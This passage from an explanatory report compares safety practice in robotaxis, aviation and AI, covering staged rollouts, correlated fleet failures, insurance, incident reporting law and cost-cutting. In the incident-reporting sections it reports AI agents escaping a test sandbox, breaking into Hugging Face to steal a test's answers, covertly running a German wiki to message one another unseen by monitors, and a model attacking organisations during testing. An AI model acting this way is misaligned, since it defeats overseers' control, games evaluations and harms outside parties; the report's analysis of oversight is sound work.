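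Rarer faults take much longer to find. Suppose an update makes one car in 1,000 stop each day. To have a 95% chance of seeing this once, the company needs about 3,000 car-days, which takes 75 days with 40 cars or about a week with 400. If the update corrects a danger, the cars without it stay dangerous in the meantime. For example, while 40 Waymos tested a correction for driving past stopped school buses, thousands of others could still drive past them.

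Staging also fails if the company doesn't recognise the fault when it appears. Anthropic released changes to small groups first, but its tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Microsoft's July change, by contrast, ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, Spiker (2026) reported in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*. The company's laboratories had tested it on less powerful machines with a different mix of traffic. Another month of monitoring would have revealed the fault only if the conditions that triggered it had happened to occur.

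Automatic reversal restores the previous version when a warning sign, such as the number of crashes, passes a set level. It limits the damage from a fault that appears soon after release, provided the machines can still receive instructions. The computers that CrowdStrike crashed often could not. Office Watch reported that Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not help because the change was months old, and that waiting traffic overloaded each server Microsoft restarted.

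Reversal has other drawbacks. The company has to keep the old version working with everything it has changed since, and a sensitive trigger will sometimes reverse a good update because of unrelated problems. The old version may also have its own faults, especially if it lacks the long safe record of the A320's earlier software.

### Failing safely without help

It is reasonable for one car to stop when it loses its connection, but a hundred cars stopping on a ring road create a new danger. A better fallback would let each car leave the traffic lane and park using only its own sensors and computer. A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, would require something close to this. According to the 凤凰网 commentary, a driving system would have to control the car sensibly by itself when communications or remote help failed.

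This requires more capable equipment in every car, and the company has to test it in conditions it hopes will be rare. It also creates a safety risk, because a car requests confirmation when its software is uncertain, and a car that does so less often will sometimes proceed when a person would have stopped it. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars more information about regional outages. The cars can reasonably send fewer requests if this information lets them detect that the whole district has lost power, but if it only makes them more likely to proceed when uncertain, it will reduce traffic jams while raising the risk of collisions.

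Server operators face a similar choice. Microsoft could have confined the failure by turning some customers away instead of sending their traffic to the remaining servers. But on nearly every other day, moving the traffic keeps those customers online.

The alternative is to hire enough people for the worst hour. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute to handle. That keeps about eight people busy, and a company might employ 12 per shift. If 600 of the cars need help within a few minutes of each other, 12 people would take 50 minutes to handle the requests. Handling them in five minutes would take 120 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Staff in other cities could help, unless the same fault had stopped the cars there too.

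The emergency phone line also needs spare capacity. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that a passenger named Lu was stuck on Wuhan's Third Ring Road for nearly two hours, with trucks speeding past on both sides, and that his calls to the number on the car's screen kept cutting off. FintecDaily quoted another passenger who pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds and got out. If early callers got through and later ones didn't, the line probably had too few people answering.

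### Competitors as a backup

Smith and Wansley argue that competition between robotaxi companies can provide redundancy, a backup that does not fail in the same way as the main system. If hackers force one company to ground its fleet, a rival can carry the stranded passengers, and different security methods make it harder to attack both at once. Competing companies may also develop different ways to test safety, and each method can serve as a check on the others. Eventually one car might contain two independently built driving systems, with one ready to take over from the other. Smith and Wansley admit the irony of promoting competition so that competitors can later combine their technology, but say aviation largely followed this path.

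The formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. The table divides the same 4,000 cars among companies whose faults are independent of one another and keeps the correlation within each company at 0.1. It assumes that the correlation comes from rare stoppages of a company's entire fleet.

| Companies | Average failures a day | Standard deviation | Typical large stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with 4,000 cars | 4 | 40 | 4,000 cars once in 27 years |
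| 2 with 2,000 cars each | 4 | 28 | 2,000 cars once in 14 years |
| 10 with 400 cars each | 4 | 13 | 400 cars once in 2.7 years |

Competition among ten small companies makes stoppages more frequent but smaller, and a city can cope with 400 stalled cars more easily than with 4,000. But each company learns from only a tenth of the driving, which could raise the average above 4 failures a day. If it rose to 6, the city would have about 730 more failures a year. Avoiding one day with 4,000 failures would then mean almost 20,000 extra failures over 27 years.

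Independence is also hard to achieve. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran each through a million tests. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have by chance, because different programmers made mistakes on the same hard cases. Rival driving systems may well have trouble at the same junctions. They also depend on the same power grid and mobile phone network, so a second robotaxi company in San Francisco would have faced the same traffic lights that had gone out. A rival can pick up stranded passengers only if it has idle cars, and competition discourages it from keeping many.

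A government's response to one company's failure can also hurt its rivals. After the Wuhan stoppage, China suspended new licences for driverless cars, which stopped Apollo Go's competitors Pony AI and WeRide from expanding, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that authorisations resumed in July. The pause made some sense while nobody knew whether other companies' cars had the same weakness. But a city that wants a backup should at least let an unaffected company keep running the cars it already has.

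A single AI developer can get some of this protection by running its model on several platforms, though this doesn't help when the flaw is in the model itself. Anthropic serves Claude through its own interface and through Amazon and Google, on three kinds of chip. The fault that misdirected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour never affected more than 0.18% on Amazon's service, and the two faults in text generation did not affect either partner. However, Anthropic has to check each change on every platform, and the different symptoms made the faults harder to diagnose.

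### Many firms relying on one algorithm

A deployer can avoid that last problem by choosing a different developer's model, but it may have little reason to. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published a model of what they called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. In their model, two firms hire in turn from the same applicants, and each can rank them with a shared algorithm or with its own less accurate human judges.

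If two firms hire with the same algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the best remaining person on the same list, which contains the same mistakes. If each firm uses its own judges, the second firm assesses the candidates afresh and often gets its own first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the two firms together can hire worse people with the algorithm than with their judges, even though the algorithm is more accurate and each firm does better by using it whatever the other does. This can happen without an outage or a bad update.

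The same incentive applies to pharmacies, although the result doesn't carry over directly because they are not competing for a limited supply of correct answers. Each pharmacy is right to choose the model that scores best on questions about medicines. But if they all choose the same one, a customer who doubts a dosing schedule from one pharmacy's assistant and asks another pharmacy's assistant may get the same mistake again and take it as confirmation. A second opinion from a slightly worse model that makes different mistakes would be more useful to her.

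### Why insurers price shared faults differently

A motor insurer can set its prices mainly from the average cost of crashes, because most crashes are independent and losses even out across customers. The average is not enough when a shared fault can stop a whole fleet at once. Suppose each failure in the 4,000-car fleet costs the insurer $1,000. The insurer expects to pay about $1.5 million a year whether or not the failures are correlated. If they are independent, the worst day in ten years costs about $13,000. If the whole fleet can stop together, the insurer needs $4 million available at all times. If investors want a 10% return for supplying that money, the insurer has to charge another $400,000 a year, a rise of more than a quarter.

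An insurer also has to estimate how often a failure will hit many customers at once, and there is little history to go on. Claims Journal reported that after the Microsoft outage, the analytics firm CyberCube thought insured losses would most likely be under $100 million, while the insurance broker Acrisure estimated $700 million. They disagreed partly about how many policies would pay out. Some policies cover only malicious attacks, and cover for a technical failure at an outside provider commonly starts only after 8 to 12 hours. The severe disruption lasted about 18 hours, but a business also had to have lost income, and most firms can manage for a day without email.

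These terms protect insurers from having to pay thousands of customers at once, and they leave much of the cost with the customers. The reinsurance broker Marsh Re called this danger accumulation risk, meaning that many policies that look separate all depend on one dominant supplier. Private cars could create the same risk. If an insurer covered 4,000 Cybercab owners, one bad update from Tesla could produce claims from all of them on the same day, even if the insurer thought it had spread its risk across 4,000 households.

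## How incidents are reported and turned into fixes

Suppose a hazard, such as a traffic light hidden by a low branch, turns up once every 10 million miles of driving. A motorist who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once every 830 years. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in early 2026, would meet it about once every two and a half weeks.

Those figures are averages. If the hazard occurs at random, the chance of encountering it at least once in m miles is 1 − e^(−m/10,000,000). The motorist has about a 6% chance of encountering it in 50 years of driving, while the fleet has a 95% chance of encountering it within seven and a half weeks.

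About 17,000 private motorists together drive 4 million miles a week, as much as the fleet, so one of them will also come across the light hidden by the tree every two and a half weeks. But it will be a different driver each time, who brakes hard and tells nobody. The fleet's engineers can learn faster because all of its incidents are reported to them.

A company that sells connected cars can collect evidence in the same way. Tesla employs people to label video from customers' cars. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited former labellers who described repeated incidents in which Teslas hit a concrete wall, failed to avoid a construction zone or nearly struck children. If they are right, Tesla had evidence of these incidents, whether or not it acted on it.

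### From an incident to a fix

An incident makes the next trip safer only if someone notices it, records it, finds the cause, fixes it and checks that the fix worked.

Incidents that do no damage are the easiest to overlook. A robotaxi company can search its data for hard braking, but a car that drives into a closed lane may never brake hard. AI developers have the same problem. In 2026 outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts and using the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that no monitoring system had caught this activity.

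The quality of the record depends heavily on the vehicle. An ordinary car's event data recorder saves a few seconds of speed and braking data in a crash, and usually nothing after a near miss. A robotaxi keeps video and sensor data from the whole lead-up to an incident. Outsiders can use that data only if the company hands it over, and in *Benavides* an independent researcher had to recover data that Tesla had said did not exist.

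Investigators can also stop at the first cause that fits. Once a police officer has written "driver inattention" on a report, people might never ask why three other drivers missed the same stop sign. Engineers can do the same with software. For example, Waymo's school-bus update may have corrected only one of several causes.

Confirming that a fix worked takes a lot of driving. If a fault used to cause one incident every 10 million miles, the fleet must drive about 30 million miles without another incident before its operator can be 95% confident that the rate has fallen at all. The fleet covers that distance in seven and a half weeks, while one motorist would need 2,500 years.

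### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran her over. According to Cruise, its software mistook the frontal collision for a side impact. It also failed to detect that she was pinned underneath, so after stopping, the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

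Cruise had an excellent record of the crash, and many of its employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began briefing officials. Cruise later said it had tried to provide a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but that officials received only part of it because of "internet connectivity issues", Electrek (2024) reported. The employees at these meetings did not mention the dragging aloud and relied on the video to show it, according to a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors had hired to investigate.

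Cruise left the dragging out of its written crash report to NHTSA and out of the update it sent ten days after the crash. The company included the dragging in its 30-day report, as Bryant Walker Smith noted in a commentary for Stanford CIS. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. Cruise then paused its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

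Welch (2024) reported in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that the law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. Employees had also concentrated on correcting news stories that blamed Cruise's car for the initial collision. Smith pointed out that the law firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing from General Motors' own, although General Motors was also its client.

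In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. It had therefore noticed the incident, recorded it, found the cause and corrected it within about five weeks, but it failed to tell the truth about the collision. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports, and another $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. These were small sums for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permit hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

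### Did other companies miss the lesson?

Aleksandar Bauranov argues in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the crash should have led the whole industry to examine its cars. Eight months later, a turning Waymo struck a metal barrier, which caught on the car. The Waymo kept driving toward the side of the road, pushing the barrier and scraping five parked vehicles. Bauranov adds that NHTSA's crash database shows robotaxis continuing to move after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. He blames a system that treats each failure as a problem only for the company that had it.

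The two crashes look alike, but Bauranov gives no count of the later incidents and no rate per mile. The crashes may also have had different causes. A car that misclassifies a frontal collision as a side impact needs a different fix from one that detects the impact but not the object stuck to its bumper. Moving after a minor collision is often right, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause a second crash.

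Waymo was also unlikely to have missed the lesson of the Cruise crash. It was the best-known robotaxi accident in the world, and both the recall notice and Quinn Emanuel's report were public. But nobody required Waymo to test whether its own cars could drag something, or to show a regulator the results. Secrecy between companies doesn't explain some of Bauranov's other examples either. He counts more than 20 illegal passes of school buses in one school year, all by Waymo, which already had the evidence from its own cars.

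Bauranov also says that Waymo provides more than 95% of American robotaxi rides. Most lessons will therefore come from Waymo, and its smaller rivals would benefit most from hearing them.

### How aviation shares lessons

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

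The crash helped persuade the FAA to set up a confidential reporting system in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone and removes their names before sharing them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Many airlines also run flight-data programmes, which check recordings from routine flights for warning signs such as landings that were too fast. FAA rules generally prevent the agency from using this data to punish the airline or its pilots. A shared system called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing combines such data from dozens of airlines. This can reveal a pattern that one airline might miss, such as awkward approaches to a particular runway that each airline sees only twice a year.

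After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It cannot fine anyone or order changes, and the law bars lawyers from using its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages. This gives companies less reason to fight its findings, though victims still have to prove their case with other evidence.

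One crash can lead to changes at many airlines. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilots then held the aircraft in a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift, until it hit the water. Finding the fuselage took two years and an estimated $40 million, according to Bauranov.

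Air France Flight 447 sent 24 automatic maintenance messages in its last minutes, some of which pointed to faulty speed readings. By the end of August 2009, before the flight recorders had been recovered, the European regulator EASA had ordered airlines to replace the suspect model of speed sensor on Airbus A330s and A340s. Other manufacturers tested their own sensors in icy conditions, and regulators around the world required airline pilots to train for stalls at high altitude.

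Bauranov treats the case as a model for robotaxis, and in many ways it is, but earlier warnings did not prevent the crash of Flight 447. Crews of other A330s and A340s had already lost their speed readings in similar conditions. Air France had begun replacing the sensors only days before the crash and had not yet replaced the ones on that aircraft. The training was also slow to arrive, as American airlines had until March 2019 to comply with the FAA's rule, which responded to both this crash and one near Buffalo in 2009.

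Private pilots benefit from only part of this system. They must notify the NTSB of accidents, and they can report to NASA on the same terms as airline crews. But the NTSB investigates many minor accidents with little more than a telephone call and the pilot's own account, and most small aircraft carry no flight recorder. An airline's analysts will probably tell a captain who lands too fast, but a private pilot who does the same may never know. Pilots can volunteer data from a tablet or their cockpit instruments to a shared database, but those who do are probably more careful than average.

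### Applying this to robotaxis

Bauranov wants NHTSA to define standard incident categories and collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. He also wants independent public analysis of some serious incidents and a confidential channel for voluntary reports. His most important proposal is a safety directive that would apply to every robotaxi company. If one company's car did something dangerous, NHTSA could require all the others to test for the same behaviour, correct it and prove by a deadline that they had done so.

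Bauranov models this on the airworthiness directive, which usually applies to one type of aircraft or part, such as the speed sensors on A330s. His directive would apply to a kind of behaviour in systems that share no software. After the Cruise crash, for example, Waymo might have had to put a dummy under a car and show that the car stayed still. That would have been an easy test of an obvious danger. A requirement such as "responds safely to emergency scenes" would be much harder to test, because no two scenes are alike.

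NHTSA has tried a weaker version. On 8 July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. The letter described cars that blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). NHTSA named no companies and promised to meet developers by the end of the month. It told every company about the problem but did not order any of them to run a particular test. Four months later Waymo recalled its fleet over the way its cars responded to police directing traffic.

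Binding rules may follow. A week after the letter, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

The NTSB investigated the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, and in July 2026 it had an investigation open into Waymo, so Bauranov isn't quite right to say that the industry has no independent investigation. But the NTSB chooses which road crashes to investigate, whereas it must investigate aircraft accidents.

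### What American companies must report about crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. It applies to 106 named companies but not to individual motorists, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). A company must report a crash within five days if the system was on in the preceding 30 seconds and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driverless systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes that require a tow truck, and companies must report most less serious crashes monthly. Companies don't have to report the less serious crashes for Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's supervised software.

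The manufacturer must report a crash even when a private owner was in the car, so a Cybercab's buyer would not have to file anything. But the company has to report only crashes it hears about, from its own data, a customer, a lawsuit or a newspaper. A carmaker whose vehicles send back little data will hear about fewer crashes, so its vehicles will look safer than they are.

The order also covers only crashes, so it did not require reports when Waymos drove past school buses or into closed freeway lanes without hitting anything. Several commenters asked for changes, but in May 2026 NHTSA refused to add near misses or total mileage, mainly because of the burden on companies. It described the order as an early warning of possible defects, not a way to compare systems, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation.

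NHTSA has a reasonable case against collecting reports of near misses. A large fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would produce 4,000 reports a week if its cars braked hard once every 1,000 miles, and the agency lost a quarter of its staff in 2025, according to Bauranov. A shared database like the airlines' would be a better place for these reports. The case against reporting mileage is weaker, since mileage is one number a month, the companies already know it, and without it nobody can tell whether 20 crashes are many or few.

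Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential business information out of the data it publishes each month. For almost a year, Tesla used this option to withhold the whole description of every crash in its robotaxi service, while other operators of driverless systems published theirs. Tesla argued that rivals could use the descriptions to judge its progress and that it would "suffer financial harm". Tesla had released all 17 descriptions by May 2026, as Electrek reported in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

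The descriptions made Tesla look better in several cases, because other drivers had hit its stationary cars. But in two crashes, a remote operator had taken over a stuck car and driven it into a metal fence at 8 mph in one case and a construction barricade at 9 mph in the other. Every robotaxi company with remote staff could have learned from these crashes. Waymo had published its descriptions all along and still had by far the largest service, so publication probably would not have ruined Tesla.

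Late reports are also a problem. In October 2025, NHTSA told Tesla it was auditing the company's compliance because numerous reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

### Reporting AI incidents

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

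California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

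The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much the definition can leave out. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards turned off and internet access cut off. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

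Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that California law may not have required a report. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents may have been deceiving OpenAI, or simply using every means they had to finish the task, and finding out which would require the information that a report is supposed to provide.

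They would instead require reports of events likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks. The aim is sensible, but the legal duty would be vague because a company would have to guess which events qualify. A list of specific events would be easier to enforce. It could include any case in which a model gains internet access that its developer meant to deny it, whether or not anyone was hurt.

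The EU has two separate reporting duties, one of which is Article 73 of the AI Act. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to report any incident that leads directly or indirectly to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights or major disruption of critical infrastructure (DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission (2025) said in its draft guidance that one purpose was to let authorities spot harmful patterns early. The Commission originally gave August 2026 as the start date, but the high-risk rules now begin in December 2027, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before then.

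Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, according to The Next Web. OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki, but the Commission would not say when, and the agents had done no measurable harm that would clearly trigger either deadline.

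| Rule | What triggers a report | Usual deadline | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order | Specified crashes with automated driving on | Five days, or the middle of the next month for less serious crashes | Monthly data, with some parts hidden |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days | A yearly anonymous summary, first due in January 2027 |
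| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | No required publication |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days, or less for deaths and major disruption | No required publication |

It is uncertain whether Article 55 covers models that a company has never released. The Next Web reported that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal, and that the reporting duty begins when a provider puts a model on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that the Act may not cover future ones.

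In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing, for more information on how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month or in January.

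The pharmacy customer who broke her hip after following a chatbot's dosing schedule would probably not appear in any of these reports. Her injury would not meet California's definition, and the chatbot is probably not a high-risk system. The model's developer might have to report the injury under Article 55, but only if its model is among the most capable and someone told the developer about her fall.

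### What a developer can see

Once the developer of the pharmacy's hosted model hears about her case, it can search its logs, if they still exist, for similar advice to other people and warn every deployer whose customers received it. This is an advantage over the pharmacy, which can search only its own conversations.

The developer of an open-weight model has no logs to search when people run the model on their own computers. It may know how many people downloaded the file, but it learns about bad advice only from complaints, news stories or research papers. Like the 17,000 motorists, ten thousand people running the model at home use it a great deal between them but leave no shared record. Outside researchers, however, can examine the model itself and publish what they find without the developer's permission. A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can also keep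 logs, much as a hosted developer does.

The logs that help safety investigators can also expose the people recorded in them. A customer who asks a chatbot about her epilepsy tablets reveals her illness to the developer, and a court can order the developer to share such conversations with others. In November 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to give the New York Times and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Cars raise the same concern. In 2023 Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared private videos from customers' cars with one another. Robotaxi cameras also film pedestrians who have not agreed to be recorded.

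Developers can limit the loss of privacy by deleting most conversations quickly and keeping those that a filter has flagged as dangerous. This works only for dangers the filter already recognises. They can also use software that groups conversations by subject, so that staff read summaries instead of individual messages. Anthropic described such a tool, Clio, in 2024. Clio leaves out very small groups to protect the people in them, so it could reveal that thousands of people ask about medicines but might miss the four who received a dangerous dosing schedule. Someone has to be able to open those four conversations, ideally with a recorded reason and a second person's approval.

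### Why companies keep lessons to themselves

A company that reports a fault may be giving evidence to the next person who sues it. It may also look worse than a rival that reports less, and reveal how far its technology has progressed. Even without these risks, it has little to gain from reporting. Suppose a company spends $3 million finding a fault, and sharing the result would save nine rivals $2 million each. The rivals would save $18 million in total, while the company would gain nothing and face stronger competitors.

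Companies have some interest in their rivals' safety, because a bad accident can hurt all of them. After Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China suspended new licences for its competitors too. But a company can also benefit when a rival fails, as Waymo did when Cruise closed and left it with nearly the whole American market. Companies therefore cannot be relied on to share everything voluntarily.

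Arnold and Llerena argue that requiring companies to share AI incident reports would add little work once the companies have investigated. They want governments to pass the reports to experts, allies and, where it is safe, the public, because reports are of little use if they stay in a state office with no power to act on them. New companies would benefit most, since they have the least experience of their own.

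The best argument against mandatory reporting is that it can discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company must report whatever a safety assessment finds, it can avoid the duty by doing a poor assessment or none. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum standards for assessments and let companies submit some findings anonymously. Publishing reports also carries a security risk, because a detailed account of how an AI agent broke out of its test environment could help someone else's agent do the same. Publication may have to wait until other developers have fixed the vulnerability.

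Complete confidentiality would also be a mistake, because people hurt in a crash need evidence and the public needs to know whether a company can be trusted. A reasonable model is aviation, which makes accidents public but keeps near misses confidential so that people will admit to them. Under that rule, Cruise would have had to disclose the dragging regardless of what its lawyers thought, while a remote operator who almost drove into a fence could report it without fear of losing their job.

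When a robotaxi company corrects a hazard, it would be safer to share a description of the hazard and a test for it than to share the correction itself. Each company could then write its own software to pass the test. If every company copied Waymo's correction for closed freeway lanes, they would all copy any flaw in it.

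## Commercial pressure on safety margins, and the safety record

Suppose a robotaxi company gives 500,000 rides a week and pays staff $2 to clean and test the car's sensors before each ride. Dropping this work would save $1 million a week, or $52 million a year. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), so a real operator could face a choice of this size.

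A serious accident can cost far more. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, which never recovered from one. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, write that a single crash shut down Uber's programme too. This slightly overstates what happened. Uber resumed testing nine months after its car killed Elaine Herzberg, and did not sell the business until 2020.

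If $10 billion is at stake, the check pays for itself by cutting the annual chance of such a crash by just over half a percentage point. No company can measure a change that small. If dropping the check raises the chance by two percentage points, the expected loss is $200 million a year, almost four times the saving. But the company still has a 90% chance of going five years without that crash, and by then it will have saved $260 million. Each year without one will look like evidence that the check was unnecessary. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern "normalisation of deviance" in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA had grown used to damaged seals on earlier flights.

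This margin may be worth cutting. At six miles a ride, the company's passengers travel about 156 million miles a year. NHTSA estimated the harm from American crashes in 2019, including lost quality of life, at about $1.4 trillion, or roughly 42 cents a mile. At that rate, 156 million miles of ordinary driving causes about $66 million of harm, so the check would have to prevent nearly 80% of it to be worth $52 million. The company might keep the check anyway for fear of losing its permit. A fleet operator can therefore overspend on preventing dramatic crashes while neglecting harm that nobody attributes to the company.

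### When the saving wins

A robotaxi with a dirty sensor may crash the same night and be caught on video. The developer of a medical chatbot saves money immediately by testing fewer questions about medicines, but the harm may take months to appear. A doctor who treats a broken hip may never hear about the dosing advice that led to the fall, so the developer may never learn about the harm.

A shortage of cash has a similar effect, because a company that will run out of money in six months gains little from a precaution that pays off over ten years. It may also be judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money left to pay for the harm it does.

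Individual owners also cut safety margins, for example by driving another winter on worn tyres to save money or reading a message at 60 mph because they are in a hurry. Lapses by drivers seem to matter much more than poor maintenance. When NHTSA investigated 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, it assigned the critical reason, usually the last failure before the crash, to the driver in 94% of cases and to the vehicle in about 2%. This method understates the effect of maintenance, because worn tyres can turn a driver's small mistake into a crash. A driverless fleet eliminates distracted driving, but a manager's decision to run tyres for another 5,000 miles affects every car in the fleet.

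### Do poorer airlines have more accidents?

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether financial trouble erodes safety by following 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the airline's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. Because the margin came from the year before, the cost of those accidents could not explain a low profit. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. For an airline with 500,000 departures a year, that is one accident fewer every eight years.

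The estimate is imprecise. If profits had no effect, chance would produce an association this strong about 7% of the time. But the association became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in better and worse years. This makes it harder to explain the association by saying that some airlines have good managers who produce both profits and safety.

Smaller airlines account for most of the effect. Among them, the same rise in margin was associated with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents, while Rose found no clear effect among the largest. Accidents were too rare for her to be sure that the groups differed, so she also examined reports of incidents, meaning hazardous events short of an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. At large airlines,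 higher profits were associated with more reports, perhaps because more profitable airlines report a larger share of their incidents.

Rose suggests that the FAA may supervise the largest airlines more tightly, which would leave them less room to cut safety when profits fall. Her data also show no rise in accident risk after 1978, when the United States let airlines compete freely on fares and routes. The FAA's safety rules still applied to all of them.

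Later studies support a link between money and safety but report different patterns. In 2004, Gregory Noronha and Vijay Singal found that airlines with stronger bond ratings had better safety records. Peter Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to a summary from his university, BYU, airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target, and each 10% deviation from the target went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Madsen does not think managers consciously decide to cut safety spending to reach a profit target.

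In both patterns, more profit goes with fewer accidents above the target, but they conflict below it, where Rose's results imply that an airline becomes more dangerous as its losses grow. Madsen studied a later period and a larger sample, and regulators may by then have been watching distressed airlines more closely. If he is right, an inspector who visits only the airlines closest to bankruptcy will miss those a few percent short of their profit target and looking for savings.

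### Taxi drivers and trucking firms

*Moral Hazard in Leasing Contracts* (Schneider, 2010) tests the effect of ownership more directly by comparing all of New York City's long-term taxi lessees with drivers who owned their taxis. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears part of the cost. For example, a lessee who brakes hard and skips an oil change leaves the taxi's owner to pay for much of the wear.

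Careful people may also be more likely to buy a taxi, which would make owners look safer even if owning changed nothing. To account for this, Schneider used a statistical method designed to separate the effect of the contract from the kind of driver who chooses it, and he followed drivers who switched from leasing to owning. He concluded that moral hazard explained a sizable share of the lessees' accidents, driving violations and failed vehicle inspections.

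In *Do Social Connections Reduce Moral Hazard?* (2011), Jackson and Schneider found that moral hazard was much smaller when drivers leased from someone in their own country-of-birth community. Drivers may care more about the opinion of people they know, or may expect those people to hear about their driving.

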